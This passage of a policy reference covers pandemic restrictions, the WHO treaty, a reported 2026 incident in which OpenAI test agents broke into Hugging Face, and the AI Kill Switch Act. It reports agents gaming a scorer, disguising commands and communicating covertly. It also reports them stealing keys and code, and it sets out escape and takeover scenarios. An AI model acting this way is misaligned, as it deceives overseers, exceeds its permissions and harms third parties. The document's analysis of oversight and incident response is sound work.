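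Many countries reached high scores in the spring of 2020, eased off between July and September, and tightened again as cases rose. England's second lockdown, in November, left schools and some workplaces open and had a weaker effect than the first. Knock and colleagues estimate that each infected person passed the virus to an average of 0.88 others halfway through the second lockdown, compared with 0.68 halfway through the first. Some countries kept their borders shut for longer. Australia closed its borders to most foreigners on 20 March 2020 and did not fully reopen them to vaccinated visitors until February 2022.

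The International Monetary Fund counted about $17 trillion in government support worldwide by the autumn of 2021, including loans and guarantees. That is around twice the cost of the wars that followed September 11, in less than a tenth of the time. Much of it went to making the restrictions bearable for the people and companies that lost income because of them.

A smaller part of the money went to vaccines, and it probably did more good per dollar. The US government paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown whether they worked. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. In the effort model at the start of this reference, lockdowns raised $e$, the amount of effort, and vaccines raised $k$, the protection each unit of effort provides. By the second half of 2021, governments could relax most restrictions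 without a return to the death rates of 2020.

But vaccines did not eliminate the virus. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the Omicron variant was milder but more contagious, and its wave from late 2021 to mid-2022 killed over 30,000 people in the UK. The Inquiry notes that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Mobilization on this scale bought time and saved many lives, but it never stopped COVID-19 the way a few months of isolation had stopped SARS.

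### Did people get tired?

The most thorough study of how well people followed the rules is *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt et al., 2021). The researchers combined nearly 239,000 survey responses from 14 countries with mobile phone movement data from 124 countries, covering March to December 2020. Because people go out more when the rules allow it, they used the Oxford tracker to adjust for how strict the rules were. They then compared each later month with the first 30 days after a country's first compulsory measure.

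Physical distancing fell for five to six months. In the surveys, reports of avoiding gatherings and staying in dropped by 15 percent. The phone data suggest a much larger decline, with 44 percent of the initial increase in time at home gone by the low point. Part of that gap may come from people overstating their caution to pollsters, though the phone data also covered many more countries. The decline slowed and then reversed, but less than a fifth of the lost distancing was recovered in later months. Mask wearing rose throughout, by more than would be expected from mask rules.

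WHO and several governments called the decline "pandemic fatigue". Many behavioural scientists objected that the British and Swedish governments had assumed such fatigue from anecdotes. Petherick and colleagues think psychological tiredness may have contributed, but they did not measure it, and they list other possible causes, including lost income, changing perceptions of the danger and uneven enforcement. Lost income alone does not explain the decline well, because distancing fell at least as steeply in rich countries as in poor ones. Nor does a general exhaustion with all precautions, since people increasingly wore masks.

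Later studies partly support each side. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* surveyed almost 35,000 people in Denmark and Germany and found that those more tired of the advice reported following it less. In an accompanying experiment, making people feel less motivated reduced their intention to comply. But *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, which followed about 20,000 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022, found that adherence was mostly stable, while support for the measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic. The Dutch data begin after the period in which Petherick and colleagues saw the largest drop, so both results can be right.

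The evidence suggests that people did tire of some precautions. They kept up easy habits for a long time but cut back on those that meant giving up work, company or schooling. They also kept distancing for longer in countries where more people trusted strangers, whereas trust in institutions made little difference. Staying at home contributes to a shared defence, so it makes more sense to people who expect their neighbours to do it too, and hosting companies face the same kind of free-rider problem.

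Expecting people to tire of restrictions can do harm by itself. In *Flagging vs rising adherence*, an account of how their study came about, Petherick's team recall that some governments that were slow to respond, including the UK's, had cited doubts about how long people would keep to the rules. Judging by Knock and colleagues' numbers, this was a bad reason to wait, because it saved the public's patience for a time when each week of restrictions prevented fewer deaths.

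### The backlash

People could see the harm lockdowns did, including closed schools, lost businesses and funerals without mourners, but the deaths lockdowns prevented could only be estimated with models. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejects the argument that the March 2020 lockdown was a mistake, but it accepts that the "Stay At Home" campaign may have kept some people from seeking medical help, and that governments gave too little thought to how restrictions would harm vulnerable people. Reports that ministers and advisers had broken their own rules further damaged public confidence.

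Opposition grew most visibly where the measures lasted longest. China tried to stop every outbreak for almost three years, using mass testing and repeated citywide lockdowns. In late November 2022 protests broke out across the country, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the rules. Even a state with few limits on its emergency powers could not sustain such disruptive measures indefinitely.

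England removed its last domestic restrictions in February 2022. On 10 April 2023, President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending the US national emergency. A separate US public health emergency expired on 11 May. WHO ended the international emergency on 5 May 2023, three years and three months after declaring it. By then, most of the measures people associated with the emergency had been gone for a year or more.

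Presidents renewed their emergency powers every year after September 11 with little resistance, but many legislatures responded to COVID-19 by taking powers away from governors and health officials. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 American states that had passed laws permanently weakening public-health authority by September 2021. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in May 2021 so that a governor's emergency declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Ohio's legislators overrode the governor's veto to give themselves the right to cancel health orders.

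The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which thinks the government acted too late, also recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament on their use, so not all such limits are a reaction against public health. These limits need not slow the first response, but a law that forbids closures or quarantines altogether does, in the early weeks when those measures would help most.

The most likely reason for the contrast with September 11 is that nearly everyone had to live under the restrictions of 2020, while most Americans hardly noticed the sanctions orders and surveillance powers of 2001. An infrastructure shutdown against a rogue AI would be more like the 2020 restrictions. If a government switched off large cloud services for a month, companies and workers who had never seen the AI do anything would lose income every day and complain to their legislators. Narrow measures,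 such as searching particular servers, would create much less opposition, but defenders would need to know which servers to search. Late detection therefore makes defense harder, both because the threat has grown and because the only measures left are ones that people will not tolerate for long.

### An agreement that nobody can sign yet

Some institutions created during the pandemic remain. WHO has a centre in Berlin that looks for early signs of outbreaks, and a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank pays for preparations in poorer countries. Funding has been harder to sustain. In May 2025 WHO's members approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than first proposed. That August the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind two of the most successful COVID-19 vaccines. The United States left WHO in January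 2026.

The most ambitious result is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains that they managed this only by postponing the hardest question. (Despite the headline, the treaty has not been signed.) Richer countries want laboratories everywhere to share data on new pathogens immediately. Poorer countries shared data during COVID-19 and then waited for vaccines while others bought several doses per person, so they want a guarantee that countries that report an outbreak will also get the resulting drugs and vaccines.

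An annex is supposed to settle this, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement without it. Negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026. In November they finished another round without a text and promised one for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even then, the agreement will not let WHO order anyone to do anything. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, acknowledges that Article 22 gives WHO no power to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

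Six years after COVID-19 emerged, governments still disagree about what a country should get in return for reporting an outbreak. A country that discovered a rogue AI in its data centres would face the same trade-off. Early disclosure would help other countries prepare, but the country itself could expect frightened investors, disconnected networks and demands to inspect its servers.

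## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: a real incident and the response to it

Conficker, DarkSide, al-Qaeda and the two coronaviruses are stand-ins for a rogue AI, which had never appeared until a small case in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They took access keys and source code, but nobody was hurt and neither company has reported lasting damage. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how governments react to a catastrophe, but better evidence about how long people take to recognise that AI agents are out of control and how much they do about it when the harm is small.

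Most of the detail comes from two reports published on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no fee, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their text. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. This was far more than they could read, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found several mistakes by these agents and expect that there are others.

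### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program, and no other, to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments that were supposed to isolate them from each other and from the internet. It also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In the second week of July, it launched tens of thousands of agents.

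Many of the tasks were broken. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other, but one with an impossible task began leaving messages in an internal service they could all reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 others had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One of them became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available in a version with more safeguards.

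Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They mostly did not submit these flags, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never built such a scorer, so the flags would have passed, but the agents spent most of the following days trying to defeat the check they expected.

These agents expected scrutiny and so put much of their effort into concealment, whereas Conficker's creators apparently quit because of it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent appears to run one command but actually runs another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but they could not rule out subtler uses. The agents' written reasoning suggests they meant to fool the scorer and gave little thought to fooling people.

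Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the rest of the group information. Others looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to take part. A lineage of rogue AIs could treat its copies the same way.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the work on the scorer. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face access keys that users had accidentally made public. The agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs stored on the site. On 11 July they got into the company's internal systems. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. They ran their own commands on 41 server processes, took keys to several internal systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. OpenAI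 describes this mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their assignment.

### When it started

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* dates the start of the incident to 9 July, when Hugging Face's evidence begins. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first action Hugging Face could recover took place at 02:28 UTC that day. OpenAI's logs go back further. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July (still the afternoon of 7 July in California). So 8 July is the best date for the start of the episode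 that led to the break-in.

However, other OpenAI agents had first reached the internet through the same internal service on 26 May, which is the better starting point for measuring how long detection took. By then agents had been leaving each other messages for two weeks. OpenAI trained the research model during this period and later found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* also traces the behaviour to May.

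### Seen in May, understood in July

The alert that made OpenAI stop the tests came 54 days after 26 May. Staff had noticed something wrong three times before then.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and the improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the internal service and it failed. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told the software's maker about the flaw. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day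 agents set up a new message board by a different method.

OpenAI failed to recognise what was happening. The staff on call treated the activity as a side effect of a test that was meant to involve hacking, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Companies, too, have a damage threshold for responding, and an odd message in a software store fell below OpenAI's. The July repair removed one means of communication but did not change the models that had learned to look for such means. As with Conficker, the repair contained the problem without remedying it, but these agents could find another route for themselves.

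A second remediation failure became known on 19 July. Agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the internal service and used it to regain administrator control. The intrusion could continue without any agent staying hidden, because later agents could use the tools left behind.

A separate burst of activity on OpenAI's own systems that day set off an alert at 12:03 UTC, and by 17:37 staff had begun stopping the tests. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But that alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who received an alert on 27 June let the tests continue.

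### Two companies, one break-in

Hugging Face responded more quickly. The agents broke in on a Saturday. The company's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security records, detected the attack, and the company cut off their access on Monday, 13 July. Three days later, it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had informed the police. It did not know whose system it was or which model it used.

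Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours a job that would usually have taken days. In terms of the effort model at the start of this reference, the filters reduced $k$, the effectiveness of the defenders' effort, during the response. Hugging Face recommends that others choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident.

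OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face access keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. Attribution took nine days, even though both companies cooperated and had good records. It would take longer if a lineage had no known developer, or if the developer didn't want to investigate.

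OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of disclosing problems only when outsiders force it to, and suggests that the public might never have heard of this one if Hugging Face had kept quiet. The alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own systems, so the company would probably have discovered the agents anyway, but it is harder to say whether it would have told anyone.

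| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised internet access to the alert that stopped the tests | 26 May to 19 July | 54 |
| Renewed internet access to that alert | 8 to 19 July | 11 |
| Break-in to Hugging Face's disclosure | 11 to 16 July | 5 |
| Break-in to OpenAI's disclosure | 11 to 21 July | 10 |
| OpenAI's disclosure to the first bill in Congress | 21 to 23 July | 2 |
| OpenAI's disclosure to the White House Accord | 21 July to 29 September | 70 |
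| OpenAI's disclosure to the federal task force | 21 July to 4 October | 75 |
| OpenAI's disclosure to the deadline for hiring auditors | 21 July to 31 December | 163 |

### OpenAI stops its own model

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. But staff found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. This was a small-scale infrastructure shutdown, which OpenAI could carry out with little difficulty or loss because it owned the machines and had no customers using the model.

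Some measures were more disruptive to OpenAI. It paused part of its frontier model training while it improved security, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that in late August OpenAI was still holding back some model work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Even a few weeks' delay is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race with its rivals. The delays and the pause also fit the free-rider model, because OpenAI would have borne a large share of the loss if its own agents had done something worse.

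According to Malwarebytes (2026), OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. But a month later, its technical report described improvised communication during the training of several models, and the separate model that had regained administrator control on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues could not check how widespread the behaviour was because OpenAI's agreement with them excluded the question. METR has since asked that outside investigators be allowed to search a company's training data for similar incidents.

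Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four such cases at Anthropic. The July breach was the largest known case of this kind.

### Two days for a bill, ten weeks for a pledge

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their models. Lieu called the bill urgent and, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, cited the Hugging Face breach as a case in which a model had "gone rogue". Legislators can easily introduce a bill quickly, though, and it has no legal effect until Congress passes it.

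In June, before the break-in, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. The administration kept the details confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), a group of advocacy organisations asked it to publish them.

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. In one poll, 9 percent of respondents preferred it and 53 percent preferred "artificial intelligence".) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of protection:

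- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

The clause about hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents, and the mention of training matters because the July agents were running on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. But the accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee,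 said the president was not serious about the risks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation than the June order had suggested.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about 1 February 2027). El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcement that gave the task force authority to enforce the accord. But in an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, one of its leaders, Scott Kupor, said that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. He suggested that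 officials could check the auditors' work and pursue enforcement. He opposed a general slowdown, arguing that America's adversaries would carry on.

The pledge had no deadlines until 3 December. After meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

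The federal government issued binding rules less than three weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack. It took more than four months after the Hugging Face incident just to get dates for carrying out a promise. Officials faced much less pressure this time because the incident hadn't left motorists queuing for petrol, and the president opposed new regulation of AI on principle.

A voluntary agreement could still help, because a few companies train most of the leading American models and a promise by six of them covers much of the problem. But a developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, whereas the registries that helped against Conficker gave up little. Antitrust law may even hinder cooperation. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, and that the accord's regular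 meetings could raise similar concerns.

Binding rules came from the states instead. Several now require developers to report critical incidents, Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October that create a process for approving AI auditors. Congress is considering similar duties in the FRONTIER Act. Crowell & Moring attribute this legislation partly to the summer's breaches. A duty to report would address one of the weaknesses exposed in July, since Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI chose to call. It would have done less to prevent the earlier delay, because OpenAI's staff did not think they had anything to report.

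Concern about AI was still growing three months after the disclosure. Crowell & Moring wrote in late October of "darkening public perceptions" and of regulators, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs who were investigating alleged harms more aggressively. Most single incidents don't hold attention that long, but new disclosures from Anthropic and Meta had followed the first, and by December the task force was also answering questions about AI discoveries that weaken cryptography. We therefore can't tell how long the July breach would have held people's attention by itself. The attention also led to little mobilization. The government moved few people and little money, and according to the forum essay, most of society was still not reacting at all.

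### Halfway to a takeover, or cheating in an exam?

Cotra, one of the investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation. Writing in a personal capacity, she said the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted this with approval in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*).

She compares the July incident with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, in which a single agent typically edited a test or found a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted many of them. She argues that another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company, and she thinks they will probably be able to do so within six months. These agents could recruit newer and more capable models, weaken the company's monitoring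 and eventually steer its AI development. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, considered the incident much less significant. "It's not gone rogue," Woodward told Scientific American. "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." The article describes a single agent, so he probably spoke before investigators revealed the scale of the attack. But his point about motive still holds. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in either report suggests that they were seeking power or trying to keep themselves running longer.

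Woodward also said that the agent had done what it was asked to do. That is harder to accept, because each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw, and the agents discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it. Whether the intruders were rebellious or just determined to pass a test made little difference to Hugging Face.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from impossible tasks, great persistence and messages that drew other agents in. In its experiments, agents were more than a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions OpenAI gives its public products. This is good news for customers, but it is weak evidence about the tests and training runs inside AI companies, where the newest models run first and where OpenAI had deliberately left such protections out.

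Cotra's "halfway" measures how far the agents' behaviour had changed, and the remaining half may be much harder. A rogue deployment would have to stay hidden from people who were looking for it and survive once they found it. OpenAI began stopping the tests less than six hours after the July alert and took a few days to shut down the models. That speed is only modestly reassuring, because the agents had made no serious effort to hide from people and left tens of thousands of messages where any investigator could read them.

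### What each side had to lose

The breach did not bring anyone close to ruin. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace access keys, but it found that the public models and datasets on its site, which many other companies download, were intact. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code under a misleading description, but the change never reached the live system. If agents had been able to alter widely used models unnoticed, the loss would have spread far beyond one company, and Washington might have reacted differently.

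The agents had even less at stake. One that got caught would at worst fail a test, often one it could not have passed honestly. Under the life-dinner principle, they should have made very little effort. But hundreds of them worked on the attack until their runs ended, because OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and had given some agents very large computing budgets. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. An AI's effort therefore need not reflect what it stands to lose, and defenders could face an AI that makes an extreme effort for something trivial.

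The agents also did not have to survive by themselves, and they did not multiply. OpenAI started new batches of them on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and investigators could not establish why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after that, a day before Hugging Face cut off access, so its defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack.

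A lineage that paid for its own servers would not depend on a developer in this way. The July agents had already gained some of what such a lineage would need. They took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and were able to start their own programs on machines connected to Hugging Face's systems. They used this access to work on their test. An AI that aimed to keep itself running could have tried to host copies of itself there, but it would also have needed to steal the model's weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a trained model, and to find enough advanced chips to run them.

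## The AI Kill Switch Act and existing emergency powers

OpenAI shut down its own models in July 2026 because its managers chose to. No American law required the company to be able to shut them down, and it was unclear whether the government could have forced it to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill of 23 July from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would settle both points for the largest developers. Without it, a president facing a rogue AI would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for wars, sanctions and military supplies.

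### Who the bill covers and what triggers it

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, measured at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

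If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover a new model until at least the January after its release, because the model earned nothing the year before. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which is any of the following, provided that it happens outside structured testing:

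- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

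Only the deaths-or-damage trigger requires actual harm, so officials could act after much less damage than ransomware had to cause in 2021 before the government responded. But the triggers for concealment and unintended goals are so broad that they might cover much of the deception METR observed in its spring assessment. An official who wanted to act against a company could usually find an incident that qualified.

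The 15-day deadline is also generous. If a lineage's copies doubled every three days, as COVID-19 cases did early on, there would be 32 times as many by the time the report was due.

### Orders, appeals and fines

Once an incident has occurred, the secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order through CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, explains that officials might first tell a company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability, and order a full shutdown only if that failed. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it had complied.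 CISA would then verify compliance, on site if necessary.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no end date for an order.

Fines run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the higher fine would be nearly fifteen times that amount. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15 percent of daily revenue. A very large developer might consider paying the fine instead of obeying the order, although the attorney general could also take it to court.

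### Two incidents

Suppose a hospital chain uses an AI model to schedule operations, and the developer finds that the model is hiding some of its actions from monitoring software. Concealment is a trigger under the bill, so the secretary could order the developer to disable the scheduling feature, move the hospitals to an earlier version and shut down the new one. The developer controls everything it needs to comply. Most developers would probably act before an order arrived, as OpenAI did in July. The bill matters more if a developer disputes the danger or fears that customers will leave for a rival while its model is off.

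Now suppose the model has stolen its own weights. Copies are running on hacked university computers, on servers rented from forty hosting companies, and in a data centre in a country that ignores American requests. This is also a covered incident, but the orders would achieve much less.

| Order | Model on its developer's servers | Escaped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, suspend or shut down the model | Stops it | Stops only the copies the developer runs |
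| Suspend suspicious accounts | Stops particular users | Stops escaped copies from using the developer's service |
| Preserve weights and records | Helps investigators explain the failure | Helps investigators recognise copies elsewhere |
| Allow an inspection | Confirms the shutdown | May show how the copies got out |

The secretary can give orders only to a covered company. A hosting company that unknowingly rents servers to the AI normally doesn't qualify, because it doesn't sell the model. Large cloud companies that resell the model might qualify, and the secretary could perhaps order them to stop every copy on their machines. The bill allows investigations abroad where other law permits them, but that power would not compel a foreign data centre to do anything.

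A full shutdown could even help the escaped copies. If security teams use the same model to search for intruders, they would lose access to it while the copies kept running.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and that one of the models was unreleased, whereas the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. A government lawyer could reply that the test effectively ended when the agents entered another company's servers, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. But nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model.

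### The case for the bill and Thierer's objections

The sponsors argue that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and that the law should require developers to be able to stop it. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares it to the brakes that allow a car to go fast, arguing that customers will trust agents more if someone can stop them. The sponsors also want clear legal authority for a shutdown. They say that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against two of Anthropic's models.

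*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The dates count against this, since the draft on Lieu's website is from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role. The early date may also explain why the text fits the breach so poorly.

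Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes several better objections in Reason. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires when they might otherwise have competed on safety. He fears the law would put American developers at a disadvantage because it would not bind Chinese ones. He considers any government switch over an information system extraordinarily dangerous if someone abuses it.

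The objection about speed is persuasive for escaped copies, for the reasons above, but less so for a model on its developer's own servers. The disadvantage against China seems small as long as no order is in force, since a company that runs its own servers can already switch them off. Abuse is a more serious worry because the triggers are broad and the orders have no end date. In 2010 Congress abandoned a proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure. The present bill reduces the risk of a single point of failure by leaving each switch with the company that owns the system, but it does little to reduce the threat to speech.

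CISA might also be unable to do the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. After those losses, the agency might have trouble distinguishing a software fault from an AI that conceals its actions.

### Prospects in the new Congress

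In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, someone would have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be better placed to promote it then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. President Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026),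 and lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas belong in a final law.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has 11 bipartisan co-sponsors. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Its threshold for danger is higher than that of Lieu's bill, but because the power covers internal use, it would apply to models like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Any major AI law that Congress passes seems fairly likely to include some form of shutdown power. Whether the president would sign such a law is much less certain, unless another incident changes the politics.

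### Four older laws

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in current law to an internet kill switch. According to Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, it allows a president to close telephone and internet networks, and a Senate committee took a similar view in 2010. Under the US Code's *War powers of President*, a president can close radio stations, a term that covers mobile networks, after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency. To close wire facilities, which would include internet cables, the president must instead proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

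That is an obstacle, though perhaps a small one, if the enemy is a rogue AI with no state behind it. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would restrain a president. Laura West, in an article summarised by Georgetown Law, disagrees with the common view that section 706 is sufficient. She considers current powers wholly inadequate for isolating computers or parts of a network during a massive cyberattack. She seems right about individual computers on the section's plain wording, because a server that runs a copy of an AI is not obviously a communications facility. The president could cut the server's connection, but the copy would keep running.

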